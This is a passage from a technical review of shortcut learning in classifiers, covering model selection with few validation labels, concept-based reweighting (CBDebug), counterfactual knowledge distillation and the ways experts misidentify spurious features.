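| 14 | 7.1 points | 10.7 points |
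| 20 | 5.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 133 | 0.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

The standard Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. With the training proportions, it would have only 14.

Trying many settings makes the problem worse, because the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on the smallest group, and their scores on 20 images vary independently. The chance that at least one scores 95% or more is then 97%. In practice, models tested on the same images tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller.

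Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, studied this trade-off in simulations with known groups. They designed the task so that the best settings for the overall loss differed from the best settings for the worst group's loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group's loss generally improved that loss. With 260, this tuning was unreliable, and for one randomised method it gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the overall loss. They say that people with little validation data should often tune for the overall loss instead.

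This advice may not apply when there is a strong shortcut. The overall loss is less noisy, but it is biased towards models that use the shortcut, and more data of the same kind does not correct this bias.

A small labelled group can still be enough to tell very different models apart. Kumar's two networks differ by 28.5 points on waterbirds on land. With 20 such images, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points if the errors are independent, so the better network would usually score higher. The same 20 images would be little help in choosing between two settings that differ by three points.

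An annotator can find these images without much labelling. The class labels are already available, so they only have to check the backgrounds of waterbirds. About 5% of waterbirds are on land, so checking 400 should yield about 20.

### Published comparisons still use group labels

Many published scores do not measure how well a method would work without group labels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare a wide range of methods, including several that train without group labels, but select every method's settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy. They note that this requires group labels for all the methods, and say they do it to keep the comparison consistent.

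This treats the methods equally, but it also lets ERM benefit from group labels. The table shows some of the worst-group accuracies, which Park and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.2% | 53.0% |

JTT's gain over ERM on Waterbirds was about three points, compared with 14 in its original paper. JTT and ERM both had group labels for model selection in both comparisons, so missing labels cannot explain the smaller gain. LfF did worse than ERM on CelebA even with group labels for model selection.

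Researchers could report two scores for each method, one for the model selected with group labels and one for the model selected without them. Ghaznavi and colleagues do this for EVaLS. If both selections use the same candidate models, the second score requires no further training.

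## When does expert-guided removal give the same correction, and when a different one?

A method cannot determine from the training data alone which feature is spurious, but a person who knows the task often can. In *expert-guided removal*, someone identifies the unwanted feature, then changes the model or its training data so that the model stops using it. This approach assumes nothing about what a network learns first, but it needs some way of making the shortcut visible and a person who can recognise it.

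### From a marked concept to sample weights

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents CBDebug, a method for *concept bottleneck models*. In these models, a concept extractor scores each image for a list of concepts that people can understand, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and a simple final layer predicts the class from these scores. The paper tests two such models. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each shown to the user as a set of typical image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 text descriptions from a longer list.

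CBDebug has five steps:

1. A person looks through the concepts and marks the unwanted ones, which the method deletes from the final layer.
2. The method records how strongly each training image shows the marked concepts. These scores, v, replace the missing group labels.
3. *Permutation weighting* turns the scores into a weight for each image.
4. The method adds pictures of the marked concepts to images with low weights, without changing their labels.
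5. The model trains again on the weighted and altered images.

Permutation weighting starts by shuffling the class labels in a copy of the data, which breaks any link between the labels and the concept scores. A second classifier then learns to tell original pairs of label and score from shuffled ones. If η is the probability it gives to a pair being shuffled, the image's weight is

u = η/(1 − η)

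For a perfect classifier and equally large copies, this equals

u = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

The numerator is how common the pair would be if class and concept were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is, so weighting by u removes the correlation. The table compares this formula's weights on Waterbirds, assuming v shows the background perfectly, with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user.

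| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Reported average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

With the ideal weights, 74% of the weighted birds in each class are on land. With the reported weights, 88% of the landbirds and 39% of the waterbirds are, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data, so the correction is partial. The shortfall is partly due to the second classifier, since fitting it on nine tenths of the data at a time instead of four fifths raised the average weight for waterbirds on land to 8.3. Inaccurate concept scores may explain some of the rest.

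Class balancing accounts for part of Just Train Twice's success on Waterbirds, but it cannot explain a gain from permutation weighting, which leaves the total weight of each class roughly unchanged.

Step 4 is meant to help when a few rare images would otherwise have very large weights. It subtracts each weight from the largest one, rescales the differences to lie between 0 and 1, and on most datasets squares them to get the probability of altering each image. For PIP-Net, the method pastes in patches that show a marked concept. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends the image with a generated picture of the concept, so a photo of a waterbird on water might gain some bamboo.

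### The user study

Six computer science graduate students each marked concepts for both models on Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
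| Marked concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases. The largest gain, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is also the least certain, because the scores had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. Reweighting accounted for nearly all of that gain, while PIP-Net on Waterbirds needed both reweighting and augmentation.

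Deleting the marked concepts helped PIP-Net a little and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion can fail. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the deleted ones, and a model that relied heavily on the shortcut may have little else to base its predictions on. They suspect the second problem affects Post-hoc CBM more because it has far fewer concepts.

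After a spurious concept is deleted, ordinary retraining can lead the model to use the same shortcut through a different concept. On Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM first used "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After these were deleted and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" was among its five strongest landbird concepts. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". With CBDebug, the five strongest landbird concepts all described birds.

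Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judge each of Post-hoc CBM's concepts in place of the users. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 58.3% on Waterbirds, from 84.5% to 87.5% on MetaShift and from 8.7% to 51.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. With deletion alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 2.5%. On the ISIC skin lesions, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.39 to 0.58, still close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

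These results are limited evidence that a language model can replace an expert. The prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of dataset bias. That definition almost guarantees that backgrounds will be labeled spurious. CBDebug also left some strange concepts in place, with "granite", "mirror" and "house" among the five strongest for dark hair on CelebA.

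### Comparison with methods that have no expert

In an appendix, Enouen and Galhotra compare CBDebug with Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, using only PIP-Net. They chose the settings of both methods by average validation accuracy, so that neither had group labels for tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 51.9% |
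| Learning from Failure | 75.4% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting by marked concepts | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

CBDebug leads Learning from Failure by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift, with standard deviations for CBDebug of 4.3 and 3.1 points. The fairest test of the expert's contribution is CBDebug with reweighting alone, because Learning from Failure also only reweights. That version performs about as well as Learning from Failure, so CBDebug's lead appeared only when it also altered the images. Marked concepts make this augmentation possible, since pasting in a shortcut requires knowing what it looks like, but the experiment does not show that the expert chose better weights.

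Enouen and Galhotra may have tuned Just Train Twice poorly. They tried stopping after 1, 5 or 25 epochs, with weights of 10, 25 or 50. They report the best settings, in the order of epochs and weight, as (10, 25) and (10, 5), but their search included neither 10 epochs nor a weight of 5. The reported settings match the search only if the two numbers are swapped. Even then, the search included no stopping time between 5 and 25 epochs, although the method depends heavily on this choice.

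### Correction with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared several ways of correcting a trained classifier under harder conditions. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of each class, which leaves eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The asymmetric versions have only one minority group. A fifth, real dataset shows ovarian follicles. The task is to judge their maturity, and the shortcut is their size.

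Some of the methods need group labels, so the study ran these once with the true labels and once with labels estimated by *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heatmap of what contributed to each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps, much as ExMap does. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which show the model using a shortcut.

Two of the methods belong to a family called *class artifact compensation* (ClArC). Both find a direction v in the network's features that represents the shortcut, by comparing images of one class with and without it. Projective ClArC replaces each image's component along v with a constant:

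h(a) = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

Here a is the image's feature vector, v has length 1, and z is the average over images without the shortcut. Right-reason ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on the squared change in its output along v. Both methods depend on how well v isolates the shortcut. For example, if the core feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with v, the projection also removes a quarter of the core feature's squared length.

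*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) needs no group labels. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe it as a loop:

1. An image generator changes a training image just enough for the classifier to predict a different class.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the class has really changed.
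3. If it has not, the generator changed only a shortcut. The method adds the new image to the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

The added images tend to belong to the minority. If the generator turns a smiling face with a bold watermark into a smiling face with a faint one, and this flips the prediction, the new image is a counterexample to the correlation between watermark and label. CFKD can therefore work even at ρ = 1, where there are no minority samples to upweight. The teacher only has to recognise a smile and need not suspect the watermark beforehand.

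The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, for the five datasets with usable SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | Right-reason ClArC, true labels | Right-reason ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
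| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

Averaged over these five, using SpRAy labels instead of true labels lowered the accuracy of group DRO by less than one point and that of each ClArC method by about three. In the full comparison with true labels, CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of nine datasets. It was also the only method that clearly helped on both versions of a CelebA task with hair colour as the label and sex as the shortcut.

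The set-up favoured CFKD over the reweighting methods. CFKD's "expert" was a second network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Group DRO and DFR started from a network that in most cases had already memorised its training set, which left almost no loss to reweight. For most datasets, DFR had only 32 images to retrain on. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

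Someone would also have to act as the teacher and judge the altered images. The study generated four for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 per dataset, and Bender and colleagues say a human teacher becomes impractical when there are thousands to judge. Marking concepts is much quicker, because a PIP-Net user looks through at most a few hundred.

### When the two approaches coincide

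Expert-guided reweighting and group estimation give the same kind of correction if the marked concept defines the same split as the estimated groups. Suppose an expert marks the background in Waterbirds, and the first network in Just Train Twice has learned only the background. The network then misclassifies exactly the images whose background contradicts the class, so both methods upweight the same 240 images.

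The weights can still differ. Giving every minority image a weight of 19 puts half of each class on land. Ideal permutation weights put 74% of each class on land, by counting a waterbird on land 54 times as much as one on water and a landbird on water 6.6 times as much as one on land. Under both weightings, the background does not predict the class. Learning from Failure and concept-based reweighting with PIP-Net have similar scores, which could be because they upweight many of the same images, but Enouen and Galhotra did not compare those images.

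Two methods can also use the same groups differently. With the same true labels, Delzer and Bender's group DRO averaged 71.0% on the five datasets in the table, and projective ClArC averaged 77.6%. Projective ClArC removes a direction from the features. This does not depend on the training loss, so it still affects a network that has memorised the minority.

Wrong labels are a problem for both approaches. Even if the expert marks the background correctly, permutation weighting gives a landbird mislabelled "waterbird" the same large weight as a real waterbird when both appear against a forest background.

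### When they diverge

An expert may keep a shortcut that looks spurious if they know it will work well in practice, as Enouen and Galhotra point out. For example, a classifier of coloured digits can safely use colour if colour continues to match the class after deployment. Just Train Twice would still upweight the digits whose colour doesn't match their class, and by the impossibility theorem, no analysis of the training data alone could show that it shouldn't.

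Experts can also remove a core feature on purpose, to find out what the model would use without it, whereas group estimation does this only by mistake, as EIIL did when its reference model had learned the digits' shapes.

If a network learns a shortcut late, its early mistakes do not reveal the shortcut, but a person may still find and mark the concept in the finished model. CBDebug can also handle several marked concepts at once. If a user marks both the background and the second object in UrbanCars, and the two classes are equally common, the ideal permutation weights are 0.50 for images where both match the class, 1 where only one matches, and 181 where neither does. The last group is only 0.25% of the images but would carry 45% of the total weight, so reweighting still relies on too few counterexamples.

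Algorithms sometimes find shortcuts that nobody thought to mark. When Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on tissue images from two hospitals, they expected it to group the images by each hospital's colour cast. Instead, it grouped some of them by a black bar across the picture that appeared in only one class. On the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of sex. These clusters were useless for the planned correction, but both features may have been real shortcuts in the small samples.

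CFKD lies between the two approaches. The classifier's behaviour determines which features the generator changes, and the expert judges only the result. The expert can therefore correct a shortcut they had not thought of, if the generator produces an image in which the shortcut feature has changed.

### A feature that the task needs

Some features mislead a model when it uses them alone but are still part of the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two probabilities:

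- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if one changed the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question.

Changing a director's name hardly ever changes whether a film review is positive, so the name has a low probability of being necessary for the label and a low probability of being sufficient, and a model should ignore it. In language inference, word overlap is often necessary for the label "entailment". For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the implication. Overlap is not sufficient, though, because many pairs share nearly all their words and mean different things.

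To compare the two kinds of feature, Joshi and colleagues first balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label. They then removed information about the feature from the network's representation, one direction at a time. Removing an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks they had added to some sentences, barely affected task accuracy. When they removed word overlap, accuracy on the minority group fell sharply after about 300 rounds, around when a simple classifier could no longer detect the overlap.

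A small artificial task shows why. The label is 1 if either the first two symbols in a sequence are identical or the symbol "2" appears somewhere in it, but not both. The presence of "2" need not predict the label at all by itself, but a model needs that information to determine the label from the first two symbols.

An expert who marks word overlap may therefore help or harm, depending on the next step. Balancing the data generally helps. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, balancing left word overlap about as easy to detect in the network as before, but made the exclamation marks much harder to detect. Deleting the feature, or projecting it out as ClArC does, risks removing part of the core feature. CBDebug deletes the marked concepts before it reweights the data, so it would probably work better for a background than for word overlap.

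Balancing also has limits. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label during training. The two kinds of pair seem to require different knowledge, so reweighting the high-overlap pairs cannot supply what the model needs for the low-overlap ones.

### How experts go wrong

An expert can see a real difference between groups but attribute it to the wrong feature. In the chest X-ray case, researchers tried to correct the gap by resampling the data by sex. This failed, and others later traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires.

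*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* includes experiments modelled on this case. The shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of one subgroup and 80% of the other, and both classes are equally common in each. The four combinations of subgroup and class are therefore already the same size, so balancing them leaves every weight at 1, and the share of samples where the shortcut agrees with the label stays at 0.875. This can look like a subgroup problem because a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 95% on one subgroup and 80% on the other. Across four datasets and four correction methods, some choices of groups gave worse results than no correction. Early mistakes could have been a better guide here, since they would fall on the images that contradict the shortcut, whatever the patient's sex.

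Experts also disagree on which concepts to mark. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, two users marked concepts for each trained model. Their average agreement on PIP-Net's image patches was 97.9% for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on Post-hoc CBM's text concepts it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. It is hard to tell from a phrase such as "olive crown" or "wrinkled" what the model has detected, so a person can mark the right word and remove something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists ambiguous meaning and inconsistent fidelity among the main weaknesses of concepts that a model discovers.

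The study also made the users' task fairly easy. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow, and the list of text concepts included some likely shortcuts. The participants had to recognise backgrounds behind familiar animals, so their results are weak evidence of how well a specialist would find an unknown shortcut in medical images. CBDebug also treats a marked concept as unwanted for every class, so an expert cannot remove it for one class and keep it for another.

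Specialised images make the teacher's job in CFKD harder too. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not tell from the generated images what had gone wrong, because they did not know what a correctly altered tumour should look like. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) argues that the method tolerates a teacher's mistakes as well as ordinary supervised learning tolerates wrong labels. That helps little if the mistakes are systematic, because a teacher who shares the model's shortcut would approve the altered images that should have exposed it.

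The test that an expert relies on can also exaggerate how much a model depends on a spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where one does not follow from the other. RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of such pairs in HANS but on 93.6% of those in ordinary MNLI data. The HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passive constructions, so the low score cannot be attributed to reliance on word overlap alone.

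*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets practising physicians see which parts of an image influenced a prediction and annotate the images where the model relied on the wrong area. Training then continues with a penalty for ignoring these annotations, while engineers check the overall results. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced bias and made collaboration easier. They focus mainly on conditions that often occur together in one patient, where the misleading feature may itself be a sign of disease. Deleting it from the model would then be a mistake, because the doctor wants the model to tell the two conditions apart.

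### Combining clusters with named concepts

Some methods, such as SpRAy, search for the shortcut algorithmically and describe the result in terms a person can check. But automatic clustering of SpRAy's heatmaps almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the cluster boundaries by hand. In the smiling task, 30 unsmiling faces ended up in the group with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have found the same clusters.

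Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, combine clustering with a list of possible shortcuts:

1. List concepts such as "bed", "tree" or "wrinkled", and generate example images of each. For each concept, find the direction in the network's features that separates its images from the others.
2. Cluster the training images within each class by an ERM network's features and predictions, as GEORGE does with features alone. Combine clusters from different classes to form environments.
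3. For each environment, calculate how training on it alone would change the final layer, and how far this change would strengthen the link between each concept and a class.
4. Compute the variance of this number across environments. Treat concepts with a high variance as spurious.
5. Blend images of these concepts into training images of the other classes, update the network, and repeat from step 3.

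Suppose the concept "bed" strengthens the prediction "cat" by 0.9 in an environment of mostly indoor photographs and by 0.1 in one of outdoor photographs, while "whiskers" strengthens it by 0.5 and 0.6. The variance is 0.16 for "bed" and 0.0025 for "whiskers", so the method would mix beds into the pictures of dogs. It adds the concept to other classes instead of deleting it from the cat pictures because, as Wu and colleagues warn, removing spurious attributes from the data can add noise and lead to overfitting. CBDebug later reused their generated concept images for its augmentation.

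Wu and colleagues report gains over the best earlier methods of 7.5% on an object recognition task and 9.6% on skin lesions. The method does not depend on when the network makes its mistakes, but it does require the correlation to be imperfect. If every cat in the training data were on a bed, no cluster would show that cats can appear without beds.

In this method, a person supplies a list of concepts, and the algorithm uses variance to choose which ones to remove. It cannot find a shortcut by name if the shortcut is missing from the list, and a core concept can look spurious if the clusters differ in it. For example, clusters that separated long-legged waterbirds from short-legged ones might make "long legs" look unstable. Someone who knew about birds could strike it from the list before step 5, but the algorithm does not include this check.
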